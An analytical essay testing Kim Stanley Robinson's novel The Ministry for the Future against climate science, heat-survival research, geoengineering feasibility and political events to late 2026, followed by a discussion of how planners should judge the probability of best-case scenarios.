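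Voters may also turn against a cause they associate with disorder. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent ones increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties. He used rainfall, which kept some people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. He concluded that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, when local voters became more willing to fund public schools. Violence does not always produce a backlash, because a riot can draw attention to a grievance that neighbours share.

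This research makes the novel's sabotage of coal plants more believable than its killings. A small group that damages property might make the Ministry look moderate, as long as nobody connects the two. It is much harder to believe that people would respond to Crash Day just by giving up flying. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, fewer than half as many as Crash Day, and three days later Congress authorised the use of military force with only one vote against.

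Robinson could reply that people who had seen 20 million die in a heat wave would judge the attackers differently. By chapter 74, most people in the novel think those who still burn carbon deserve what happens to them. Nobody can test whether real people would react this way, and some Indians might well do so. But the passengers came from all over the world, and their governments would spend years looking for whoever was responsible. If they traced the Children of Kali to its founder, Badim, they would find that he was Mary's chief of staff, and the central bankers would probably refuse to meet her again.

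## The novel compared with science and events since 2020

Robinson wrote the novel's early chapters in 2019 and set its first disaster in 2025, so only the story's opening years have overlapped with real ones. Worse real events can't refute the novel as a best case, because Robinson never said that his version was likely, but they can show which of the favourable developments he imagined people have already missed. Scientific evidence is a more severe test, because some steps in the story might fail even if every government agreed to them.

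### How much heat a person can survive

The heat wave in the novel's first chapter kills people at a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C. A resting person produces roughly 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through skin that is normally at about 35°C. Evaporating sweat cools the skin, but it can't make the skin cooler than the wet-bulb temperature of the surrounding air. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, the body can't lose the heat it produces, so it gets hotter until the person dies. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber introduced this limit to climate research in 2010, and researchers usually assume that a person dies after about six hours at it.

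The limit describes an unusually favourable case. As Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) point out in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, it assumes a person of average size who is naked, motionless, in the shade, fully used to the heat and able to sweat without limit. Their model limits sweating and counts a person as dead when core body temperature reaches 43°C. The table gives the highest air temperatures at which women in the model survive six hours in the shade, with the matching wet-bulb temperatures in brackets.

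| Relative humidity | Young woman | Woman over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2°C (25.8°C) | 46.4°C (21.9°C) |
| 25% | 49.9°C (31.3°C) | 45.4°C (27.8°C) |
| 50% | 43.3°C (33.6°C) | 42.1°C (32.6°C) |
| 75% | 38.0°C (34.0°C) | 37.4°C (33.4°C) |
| 90% | 35.6°C (34.1°C) | 35.2°C (33.7°C) |

The old limit is nearly right in humid air but far too high in dry air. Under that limit, an old woman could survive six hours at more than 60°C in 10 percent humidity, but in the model she dies above 46.4°C. Robinson's heat wave is humid, so the correction barely affects it. The conditions that McKibben reported from the opening chapter, about 42°C at 60 percent humidity, would kill both women.

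Experiments on volunteers in heated chambers have produced even lower figures, but these mark when core temperature starts to climb steadily, long before people are in danger of dying. According to the review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, this can happen at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 to 31°C during light activity. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that older volunteers reach that point in milder conditions than young ones. People can survive for some time past this point if they rest, but a farm worker or a bricklayer can't safely keep working.

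In April 2026, Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the model to six real heat waves between 2003 and 2024. The wet-bulb temperature never reached 35°C in any of them, according to the University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026). The highest was 30.85°C, in Larkana, Pakistan, in 2015. Yet all six included periods that were "non-survivable" for people over 65 in full sun, meaning that six hours of constant exposure would kill them. Most people manage to avoid such exposure. In Larkana, one of these periods was also non-survivable for people aged 18 to 35 in the sun, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026). Down To Earth's *‘Non-survivable’ heat already here, study finds* adds that during the India–Pakistan heat wave, conditions were non-survivable for older people in the sun on at least three-quarters of the days, but in the shade often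 on only about a quarter.

*Reclassifying lethal heat* compares a large catalogue of lethal heat waves with non-lethal ones and finds that their temperature and humidity overlap heavily, so these two factors alone don't determine who dies. None of the lethal heat waves passed 35°C wet-bulb, and more than half stayed below 25°C. Housing, age, work and electricity presumably explain much of the difference in deaths.

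Robinson gets one wet-bulb temperature wrong on the novel's first page. Frank's phone shows 38°C and about 35 percent humidity at six in the morning, and Robinson says that a few years earlier this would have been among the highest wet-bulb temperatures ever recorded. Those readings give a wet-bulb temperature of only about 26°C, which is nearly 5°C below the peak in Larkana and far from a record. People could still die on such a morning, especially after several hot nights.

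### Could a heat wave kill 20 million people?

Estimates of deaths in real heat waves are far lower. A study published in May 2026 applied death rates from ten Indian cities to every district in the country. It estimated about 3,400 excess deaths for one day of extreme heat and nearly 30,000 for a five-day heat wave, according to DT Next's *One day of extreme heat causes 3400 excess deaths across India*. Other Indian researchers told The Wire, in *Depending on their duration heatwaves may be causing 3400 to 30000 excess*, that even these figures could be conservative, though they are much higher than the government's. Counting every hot day in a year gives a larger total. *Disease burden attributable to high temperature between 1990 and 2021* puts deaths from high temperature across South Asia at about 209,500 in 2021, most of them in India.

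Robinson's heat wave kills more than 600 times as many people as the five-day estimate. But that estimate is based on heat that Indians have already experienced, mostly with the electricity on. In the novel, the power fails while the wet-bulb temperature is near the limit for healthy adults, and nobody has death records for such an event.

The closest comparison to the novel's heat wave is a simulation of Phoenix, Arizona, that Brian Stone and colleagues published in 2023. They combined a heat wave with a blackout lasting several days and estimated about 13,000 deaths in a city of 1.6 million. The same death rate in Uttar Pradesh, which has about 240 million people, would mean roughly 2 million deaths. This comparison is very rough because Phoenix is drier and depends much more on air conditioning, which only 8 percent of Indian households have, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).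 Still, it suggests that a death toll in the millions is possible, and that the novel's 20 million would require more extreme heat, a longer blackout, or both.

The danger from heat in India is growing. The country's average relative humidity was 71.2 percent in 2020–2024, up from 67.1 percent in the previous five years, the Carnegie Endowment reports. A study of the 2026 heat wave in India and Pakistan estimated that such events had become over 30 percent more likely within a decade and about 0.3°C hotter, according to the Climate Centre's *Indian met service warns of severe heatwave*. A report supported by Harvard's South Asia institute and India's environment ministry warns that up to 200 million Indians could face lethal heat as early as 2030. It calls existing protections, such as heat action plans, cool roofs and insurance, inadequate on their own and poorly carried out, according to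 Counterview's *Extreme heat poses existential threat* (2026). India still has a chance to prepare for a catastrophe like the one in Robinson's novel, where the country begins to change only afterward.

South Asian readers have criticised the chapter for other reasons. In *Southasia's place in contemporary climate fiction*, Tennekoon writes that Western climate fiction seems "almost addicted to Southasia as a theatre" for its own fears but is often badly informed about the region. Her first example is Robinson's chapter, which shows the disaster through the eyes of a white American at an unidentified charity. Antidote Zine's *The Messiah and the God-Emperor of Zurich* makes a similar point, and notes that Frank survives partly by withholding water from people who need it.

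Nearly everyone in Frank's town dies, and he doesn't know them well, so readers who see the disaster through him learn little about who would be in danger first. According to Counterview, about 380 million Indians, three-quarters of the workforce, do work that exposes them to heat. Many have to keep working through a hot afternoon or lose the day's pay. A chapter narrated by a brick-kiln worker could have been just as frightening, and a health official would have learned more from it. Robinson does give Indians a voice in later chapters, including the pilot who flies the geoengineering missions.

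### India's flights into the stratosphere

India's cabinet could order the geoengineering flights on its own, but the air force could not carry them out as Robinson describes. Oliver Morton, who wrote a book about geoengineering, called the operation "logistically highly improbable" in the seminar that Farrell edited.

A large Ilyushin transport carries about 50 tonnes, so the 5,000 flights in the novel would deliver about 250,000 tonnes. Mount Pinatubo, whose eruption the Indians want to match, released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, 60 times as much. The Ilyushin also can't fly much above 13,000 metres, while Robinson's pilots climb to 18,000. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner looked for an aircraft that could carry heavy loads to about 20,000 metres and concluded that none existed. They thought a new design could do this for an average of about $2.25 billion a year over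 the first fifteen years. India could afford that, so a later and slower version of the event is still possible.

Robinson replied that planes would work "or so my sources say". He added that sulphur dioxide forms droplets that speed up ozone destruction, and that he had since learned limestone or diamond dust might do less damage. Scientists know much less about how these would behave in the stratosphere than about sulphur, which volcanoes have put there many times. Synthetic diamond dust also costs about $500,000 a tonne, so a million tonnes would cost $500 billion.

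The flights also could not cool only India, because stratospheric winds would carry the particles around the world within weeks. The most serious concern is rainfall. The Asian monsoon depends on the land heating up more than the sea, and particles that block sunlight reduce that difference. Alan Robock and colleagues found in a 2008 modelling study that injecting sulphur dioxide could weaken the summer monsoons of Asia and Africa, which water the crops of billions of people. Jim Haywood and colleagues reported in 2013 that particles concentrated in the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. India lies entirely in the northern hemisphere, so protecting it this way might harm African farmers, whom nobody in the novel seems to consider.

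Other models give more encouraging results. In 2019 Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated solar geoengineering that offset half of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Heat extremes became milder almost everywhere, and changes in water supply got worse on less than 1 percent of the land. But they simulated it by dimming the sun, which spreads the effect far more evenly than a fleet of planes could.

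In C2G's November 2023 interview, *Why does the world now need to consider solar radiation modification?*, Robinson said that no "sure science" shows these side effects would happen, and that carbon dioxide is already disrupting the monsoon. Both statements are fair, but uncertainty about the monsoon is also a reason for caution, and India was lucky in the novel.

Another worry is that the flights spreading the particles could stop suddenly. If people spread particles for decades while still burning fossil fuels, the particles would offset more and more warming. If war or a depression then stopped the flights, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, too fast for many species and farmers to adapt. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could guard against this by keeping spare aircraft in several places, because they would have months to resume the flights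 before temperatures rose much.

Robinson told the seminar that people attribute this danger to every plan when only one carries it. He was right about his own plot, because India's particles would fall out of the air within a couple of years and the temperature would return to roughly where it would have been anyway. But the benefit would end then too. Badim expects the particles to last three or four years at most, which is already generous, yet years later the pilot says India has had no comparable heat wave, which the flights can't explain.

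Morton made a related criticism. Researchers usually imagine solar geoengineering as a programme that starts slowly and limits warming steadily for decades. If India had done this, he wrote, the book would have been very different, because some institution would have had to manage the programme throughout. He noticed that the novel's politics produce such an institution only near the end, when it is less needed. He worried mainly that solar geoengineering could prevent a disaster like Robinson's only if it came before the political changes that make people trust it, and critics on the left fear that using it would stop those changes.

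That fear is a form of what economists call moral hazard, in which protection from a risk makes people less careful. Robinson told C2G that the argument "has flatly gone away" because everyone now knows emissions have to fall. This was too confident even in 2023, because governments can know that emissions must fall and still welcome an excuse to wait. It looks even less justified now that the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

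No country has tried anything like the Indian flights. The British government's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million in 2025 for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million that year to develop its own particles. Tennessee and Florida have banned solar geoengineering, and Mexico has said it will. If India did suffer a catastrophic heat wave, it would have to act with a technology nobody has tested at scale. Robinson is probably right that few foreign leaders could tell India not to.

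### Pumping water from beneath the glaciers

Robinson told the seminar that the book's "really interesting geoengineering" was in Antarctica. A glacier's weight, friction and heat from the Earth melt some of the ice at its base, and the water lets the glacier slide towards the sea. In the novel, crews drill through the ice and pump the water to the surface, where it freezes. The glacier then settles onto rock and sediment, which increases friction and slows it down.

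The basic physics is sound. The weight of the ice pushes water about nine-tenths of the way up a borehole, so the pumps only have to lift it the rest of the way. The Kamb Ice Stream in West Antarctica almost stopped in the nineteenth century, and glaciologists suspect the cause was a natural loss of the water beneath it.

An Antarctic glaciologist gave Robinson the idea of pumping water from under glaciers, and he thought it was new. He later found that John Moore, Rupert Gladstone, Thomas Zwinger and Michael Wolovick had published a similar proposal in *Nature* in 2018. They suggested slowing glaciers by blocking warm seawater with an underwater wall, building artificial islands to hold back the floating ice, or draining or freezing the water underneath. Robinson told the seminar that the pumping had "no apparent negative consequences" and that he hoped it would begin as soon as possible.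 But Moore and his colleagues were calling for research, and they had not tested pumping on a glacier.

The best-known later assessment, *Safeguarding the Polar Regions from Dangerous Geoengineering* (2025), is much less favourable. The glaciologist Martin Siegert and more than 40 colleagues examined five proposals for the polar regions, including removing water from beneath glaciers. They considered whether each would work, whether people could do it at the necessary scale and in time, what it would cost, what harm it might do, and who would govern it. They concluded that none was feasible in the coming decades. They expected each to cost at least $10 billion to set up and maintain, and warned that the ideas could distract governments from cutting emissions.

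The hardest problem is scale. Thwaites Glacier, the most worrying in West Antarctica, is about the size of Great Britain. Its base keeps melting, so the pumps would have to run for as long as people wanted to keep the ice slow, through holes that freeze and bend as the glacier moves. A British and Korean team that drilled through about 1,000 metres of Thwaites in early 2026 lost its instruments when they got stuck in the hole. Robinson's crews would need to keep many such holes open through the Antarctic winter.

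Pumping also would not stop warm seawater from melting the floating front of Thwaites from below. This melting weakens the ice that holds back the rest of the glacier. Slowing the glacier's slide might still delay ice loss.

Siegert's critics reply that sea levels will keep rising long after emissions stop, so it makes sense to find out whether anything can slow the ice. Some have started work. The Arête Glacier Initiative, which American glaciologists launched in 2025, funds research into drying or freezing glacier beds. Another group is designing a curtain to keep warm water away from Thwaites and plans to test small versions in a Norwegian fjord. In the Canadian Arctic, a British company called Real Ice has been pumping seawater onto sea ice to thicken it. As of 2026, nobody has pumped water from beneath an Antarctic glacier to slow it. This step in Robinson's scenario may be possible,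 but the specialists who have studied it most closely don't expect it to help in time.

### Emissions and warming

People emitted about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. That was a record, about 1 percent more than in 2024. The air contained about 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, which made it the first year above 1.5°C, and 2025 was only slightly cooler. The UN Environment Programme calculated in late 2025 that the world would warm by about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or by 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges.

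Robinson was too pessimistic about the carbon limit for 2°C. He put it at 500 gigatons of carbon, but 500 gigatons was roughly how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit in 2020 and stay below 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project estimated in 2025 that, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit about 170 more gigatons of carbon dioxide, or four years' worth of emissions. For 2°C, it could emit about 1,050 gigatons, or 25 years' worth. The world has therefore almost certainly missed the 1.5°C target, but has more time to meet the 2°C target than Robinson's characters think.

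At the recent rate of increase, about 2.6 parts per million a year, carbon dioxide would reach the novel's peak of 470 parts per million in the early 2040s. This part of the scenario is still achievable, because emissions would only need to stop rising and then fall steadily over the next two decades.

The novel's fall in carbon dioxide, five parts per million a year, is much harder to believe. People and nature together would have to remove about 39 billion tonnes more each year than people emit. Oceans and forests now absorb about 20 billion tonnes a year, and they would absorb less as the concentration fell. Even with no emissions, people would therefore have to remove at least 19 billion tonnes a year. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), an assessment by an international group of researchers, put the current total at 2.2 billion tonnes, nearly all of it from planting and managing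 forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes. Robinson's characters need nearly ten times the present total within about thirty years, and trees alone can't provide it because they would need too much land.

### Treaties, courts and future generations

Robinson guessed correctly that the first worldwide review of emissions, in 2023, would go badly. He told C2G that he had just been "sticking a pin in the wall" when he wrote this in 2019. The review found that countries were far from meeting the goals of the Paris Agreement. But the COP in Dubai that completed it called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels, which no earlier COP had done. Robinson had expected a modest result that would disappoint people but still be progress, which describes Dubai quite well.

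The following conferences did not build on it. In the novel, COP29 makes the Ministry permanent. The real COP29, held in Baku in 2024, set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries, many of which called it far too little. At COP30, in Brazil in 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement did not mention fossil fuels. It did call for tripling money for adaptation by 2035.

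COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, went worse. It was the longest COP in history and ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed pact because it did not clearly address fossil fuels or provide more money. Countries also postponed a decision on a $120 billion target for adaptation.

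People disagree about who was to blame for the pact's collapse. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) says that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its flaws, and that the EU threatened to walk out unless it mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament, 2026) says that a small group of countries blocked any mention of the transition, and that a larger group then refused a text without it. The two accounts are compatible, because COP decisions need consensus, so either side could block one.

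Countries at the conference still agreed on 36 less prominent items, by the Turkish presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 percent of final energy from electricity by 2035, Carbon Brief reports. Robinson's characters make progress similarly, through groups of willing countries and institutions that stop waiting for everyone else. However, the real group has no equivalent of the carbon coin, and its members face few consequences if they ignore the electricity pledge.

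The largest setback has been the US withdrawal from international climate agreements. Donald Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the United States would also leave the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests, and the UN's panel of climate scientists. A future president could rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks, as Joe Biden did in 2021, but might need a new Senate vote to rejoin the convention. Robinson's best case needs US participation from about the middle of the story, so there is still time, but the country now has more to reverse than he imagined.

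International climate law has gone better than in the novel. Law students started a campaign, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, that persuaded the UN General Assembly to put questions about climate change to the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 all fifteen judges agreed that states have a legal duty to prevent serious harm to the climate. The duty comes from general international law as well as from treaties, so a country can't escape it by leaving the Paris Agreement. The court said that a government might break the law by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, and might then owe compensation to countries that were harmed.

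Tatiana, the Ministry's lawyer, would have welcomed the opinion, but it is advisory, so it binds nobody directly. Its main effect will probably be in national courts, where judges can cite it and governments obey rulings more often. It also treats fairness between generations as a principle for interpreting the law, which is much weaker than letting people not yet born bring a case.

The nearest real equivalent to the founding of the Ministry is the Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In it, governments promise to take account of future generations, mention a possible special envoy to speak for them, and plan to review progress at a meeting in 2028. The declaration creates no legal duties and has no budget. Robinson's Ministry has just as little legal power, but it can hire staff, who come up with the carbon coin.

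### Cheap solar power and batteries

The growth of cheap solar power, the most important good news since 2020, plays almost no part in the novel's plot. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010, 6 cents in 2020 and 4 cents in 2024. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, more than four times as much as in 2020. In the first half of 2025, renewable sources produced more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to the energy think tank Ember.

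A solar plant with batteries can now supply power after sunset on a summer evening, when millions of Indians want to run a fan or an air conditioner. BloombergNEF, a research company, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010. Packs for storing electricity on the grid averaged $70, down 45 percent in a year. Electric cars made up about 4 percent of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 and about a quarter in 2025.

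These changes needed far less agreement than the carbon coin. Chinese companies, with generous state support, built factories that made panels and batteries cheaper, and other countries bought them because they saved money. Each doubling of production has tended to lower the price. In 2025, India reached its target of getting half its electricity-generating capacity from non-fossil sources, five years early. It was still governed by the party that voters remove from office in Robinson's novel.

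Cheap solar panels give Fukuyama's critics a better argument than the novel does, because many people who might veto a tax or a treaty have no reason to stop a neighbour from buying one. They also make the drone attacks of Crash Day look even less necessary as a way to cut emissions.

But cheap solar power has mostly met new demand for energy instead of replacing old supplies. India still gets roughly 70 percent of its electricity from coal, because its coal plants can run at night and its solar panels can't. Clean power also doesn't compensate countries that depend on oil revenue. If demand for oil falls, they may cut prices to sell as much as they can while they still have buyers. Robinson's coin pays them to stop extracting it, which no real policy does yet.

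### Worse, the same or better

The table compares the novel with events up to the end of November 2026. Several entries could still change, because most of the story takes place later.

| Subject | In the novel | In reality | Compared with the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body for future generations | Governments create a permanent Ministry in 2024 | They adopt a declaration without a budget in 2024 | Worse |
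| The United States | Its central bank eventually backs the carbon coin | It has left the Paris Agreement, and its central bank has left the climate network | Worse |
| Slowing Antarctic glaciers | Pumping works | Nobody has tried it, and a large 2025 assessment judges it unfeasible for decades | Worse |
| The first worldwide review | Goes badly in 2023 | Finds the world far off course in 2023 | The same |
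| Yearly UN conferences | Achieve little for decades | COP31 ends without its main agreement | The same |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Rises to 470 parts per million, then falls | About 426 in 2025 and still rising | The same so far |
| Heat deaths in India | 20 million in one heat wave in 2025 | Perhaps 30,000 in a severe five-day heat wave | Better so far |
| International courts | Nearly useless | The top UN court finds that states must protect the climate, but can't enforce it | Better |
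| Solar power and batteries | Matter little to the plot | Much cheaper, and spreading faster than any treaty required | Better |
| Solar geoengineering | India acts alone within months of the heat wave | No country has tried it or suffered a comparable disaster | Can't yet be compared |

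## What a best-case story can tell a planner

The world has already missed some of the favourable developments in Robinson's story, such as a well-funded body for future generations, and specialists doubt that others could happen in time. The story's course of events seems unlikely, but it is still worth a planner's attention, partly because its probability is harder to estimate than it looks.

### Ten turns

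Suppose Robinson's story needs ten events to go right, such as the Indian election and the bankers' agreement, and each has a 51 percent chance (an invented figure). If success at one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability that all ten go right is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. An author could therefore choose the more likely outcome of every event and still write a story that is very unlikely to come true.

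But the turns in the novel are connected. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that disasters and protests produce a mobilised world, in which voters and officials treat the climate as an emergency. In that world each turn has a 95 percent chance of success, and otherwise it has a 40 percent chance. Each turn still has a 51 percent chance overall:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51

The chance that all ten succeed is now very different:

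0.20 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.80 × 0.40¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

The probability is now 12 percent, a hundred times higher than before, although no single turn has become more likely. Almost all of that probability comes from the mobilised world.

Robinson's critics therefore can't refute him just by listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the probabilities. They can still ask where the 20 percent chance of a mobilised world comes from. If that chance is only 2 percent, the chance of ten successes drops to about 1.2 percent. Even with the generous 20 percent, the story fails 88 times in 100. Critics can also point out that disasters may mobilise people behind the far right.

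Connected turns also make total failure more likely. The chance that all ten fail is about 0.08 percent with independent turns and about 0.5 percent with the shared cause. A planner who accepts Robinson's reasons for thinking that successes cluster should expect failures to cluster too.

The early turns would also be evidence of whether the world was mobilised. If the first three succeeded, the chance that it was would rise from 20 to 77 percent, and the chance that the other seven would all succeed would be better than even. If the first turn failed, the chance of a mobilised world would fall to about 2 percent. Real evidence is never this clear, because nobody knows that a mobilised world would succeed 95 percent of the time. Events before the disaster are also weak evidence of how people would behave after it, so the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement isn't enough to predict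 what Congress would do if Los Angeles flooded.

So far the example has assumed that all ten turns are essential. The table shows two cases with looser assumptions. In the first, any seven turns are enough. In the second, each turn can happen by either of two routes, which have the same chance of success and succeed or fail independently within each kind of world.

| What happens | Independent turns | Turns with a shared cause |
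|---|---|---|
| All ten succeed | 0.12% | 12% |
| At least seven succeed | 19% | 24% |
| All ten succeed, with a second route for each | 6% | 20% |
| All ten fail | 0.08% | 0.5% |

Alternative routes help most when they don't depend on the same conditions. A second route helps less if a lack of public support would block both. Alternatives also make a good outcome more likely without making the particular events of Robinson's novel more likely. Cheap solar power is a real example, because it cuts emissions without the carbon coin. Proof that central banks will never issue the coin would therefore rule out Robinson's plot, but it wouldn't show that climate change can't be stopped. Some steps, however, have no substitute. For example, atmospheric carbon dioxide can't fall by five parts per million a year unless people remove huge amounts of it.

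### Why a detailed story feels likely

Each detail an author adds must also be true, so it either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. Yet details often make a story feel more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect, after the logical term for two statements joined by "and".

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982 they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because the first includes every case of it, but its average estimate was more than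 three times as high, at 0.47 percent against 0.14 percent. In a similar test, people rated a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

The invasion and the earthquake each supply a cause, which makes the result easier to believe. Robinson supplies causes throughout the novel. "The central banks agree to pay for carbon" sounds far-fetched on its own. "A flood destroys Los Angeles, strikes spread, and the frightened central banks agree to pay for carbon" sounds more plausible, even though it requires more to happen.

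Readers aren't always wrong to change their minds, though. If a story shows them an overlooked route to an outcome, they should think the outcome more likely than before. But they would be wrong to think it more likely to happen by that route than to happen at all.

The novel's form may strengthen the effect. *The Low Bar* (2024), an essay on recent utopian fiction, notes that Robinson and other writers use many voices and imitation documents, such as meeting transcripts and policy reports, to make their fiction seem more realistic. Janus Athena's clipped notes on the carbon coin read like the minutes of a real meeting, but they are not evidence that a real meeting would reach the same conclusion.

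Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did. But in 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues showed that the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

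These were small experiments on simple events, and a 106-chapter novel full of setbacks might affect people differently. Still, Todd Tucker, one of the novel's expert readers, described a similar effect in the seminar that Farrell edited. He wrote that the book had left him more convinced by the idea of a job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it. When he reads about such a policy in a white paper, he said, he immediately thinks of practical problems, such as how courts would enforce the right to a job. He called the difference "the magic of storytelling". This should concern a planner, because the legal problem remains even if the story makes it harder to notice.

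Some simple precautions help. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer conjunction errors when asked how many out of 100 people fitted a description rather than what percentage did. A planning team could ask in how many of 100 possible futures the banks agree, and in how many of those the Saudis also accept the coins. The team could also write a second story with a different ending. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one outcome were less biased toward it after they also explained another plausible one.

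### Working backward

The Canadian energy policy researcher John Robinson coined the term "backcasting" in 1982 for planning backward from a desired future. He thought forecasts were of limited help to people who wanted to change energy use, because a forecast built on existing trends tends to make those trends look inevitable.

Suppose a country wants no gas boilers running in 2050, and a boiler lasts fifteen years. If nobody is to scrap a working boiler, shops have to sell the last one by 2035. Electricians must be ready to install replacements before then, so colleges have to start training them several years earlier. This gives the government a list of deadlines, though it doesn't show that the country will succeed. A minister who misses a deadline knows that the target now requires something else, such as paying people to replace boilers early.

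The same reasoning leads to the carbon coin. Somebody has to replace the oil states' income, across borders and for decades, and no existing body has both the money and the mandate to do it. Robinson gives the job to the central banks. A planner can reject that answer and still accept that he has found a gap in existing institutions.

Tucker thought planners could learn from this. He pointed out that a proposal to nationalise the whole financial system would sound radical today, but that Robinson starts with the nationalised system and works out which events would have to come before it. Tucker compared this to the "theory of change" that campaign groups write to set out how their activities should lead to their goal. He called it "a useful antidote to reflexive incrementalism", the habit of considering only small adjustments to existing policy.

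Some experimental evidence supports treating the future as if it had already happened. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely occurred than when told it was only possible. Robinson's narrators treat the future this way when they look back on the 2030s. The psychologist Gary Klein later recommended applying the same technique to failure in a "premortem", where a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why. A planner who used the novel for a backcast would do well to run a premortem afterwards.

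Even with careful backcasting, a planner can find one chain of events leading to the goal and overlook better ones. The steps may also be necessary but not enough to reach the goal, and working backward doesn't show how likely any of them is.

Henry Farrell argued that the novel shouldn't be read as a plan. In his view, its characters discover a better future by trying things whose consequences they don't understand. He called the book "an invitation to get thinking, get arguing, get doing and get changing", in which readers who reject Robinson's guesses are supposed to come up with their own. Farrell did so himself, and said the novel had been one of the main inspirations for the argument of a book he was writing with Abraham Newman. That argument was more pessimistic than Robinson's, which suggests a best-case story can provoke useful disagreement even when it doesn't persuade the reader.

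Farrell also pointed out that a planner can't rerun a novel with one decision changed. There is no second version in which the Children of Kali decide against violence, so readers can't compare the results. A researcher using a computer model can remove one policy and run everything else again.

People who read a scenario may also change how likely it is by acting on it. Shields argues in *From Climate Model to Climate Fiction* that the novel has an "operative function", meaning a practical effect on politics, partly because climate scenarios and human behaviour influence each other. Planners therefore have a reason not to treat the scenario's probability as fixed. But reading it could also make the scenario less likely, if readers feel reassured and do less. Only evidence about actual readers can show which happens.

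### Realism about politics

Monticelli and Frantzen call the novel's approach "utopian realism". They cite Young's 2011 definition of the term as a way of thinking that extends the accepted limits of practical politics but remains compatible with existing political and social conditions. They stress that it offers no fixed blueprint.

Sociologists have disagreed about how far utopian thinking should accept the present system. Erik Olin Wright wanted "real utopias" to be viable and achievable as well as desirable, and he studied existing examples such as Wikipedia and the Mondragón cooperatives in Spain. Ruth Levitas wanted people to imagine a whole different society first, and then ask what would have to change to make it possible. Wright's tests are more useful for judging a particular policy. Many people would find the carbon coin desirable, but whether it is viable depends on inflation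 and honest inspection, and whether it is achievable depends on governments that have so far shown little interest. Levitas's question is better for finding policies that nobody has thought of testing.

The label "utopian realism", like McKibben's word "realist", fits the story's institutions better than it fits how they behave. Monticelli and Frantzen admit that the change Robinson describes is imperfect and problematic, but they focus more on showing that alternatives exist than on estimating how likely they are.

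Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define something as feasible if it is "do-able under realistic assumptions". They distinguish feasible from plausible and probable with the example of Anna, a woman who might cross a lake. Her crossing is plausible if she would first have to get a boat and learn to sail, feasible if she already has a boat and is learning, and probable if she can sail the boat and needs something from the other side. Much of Robinson's story is plausible in this sense. For example, the Federal Reserve could buy carbon certificates, but only if Congress first changed the law.

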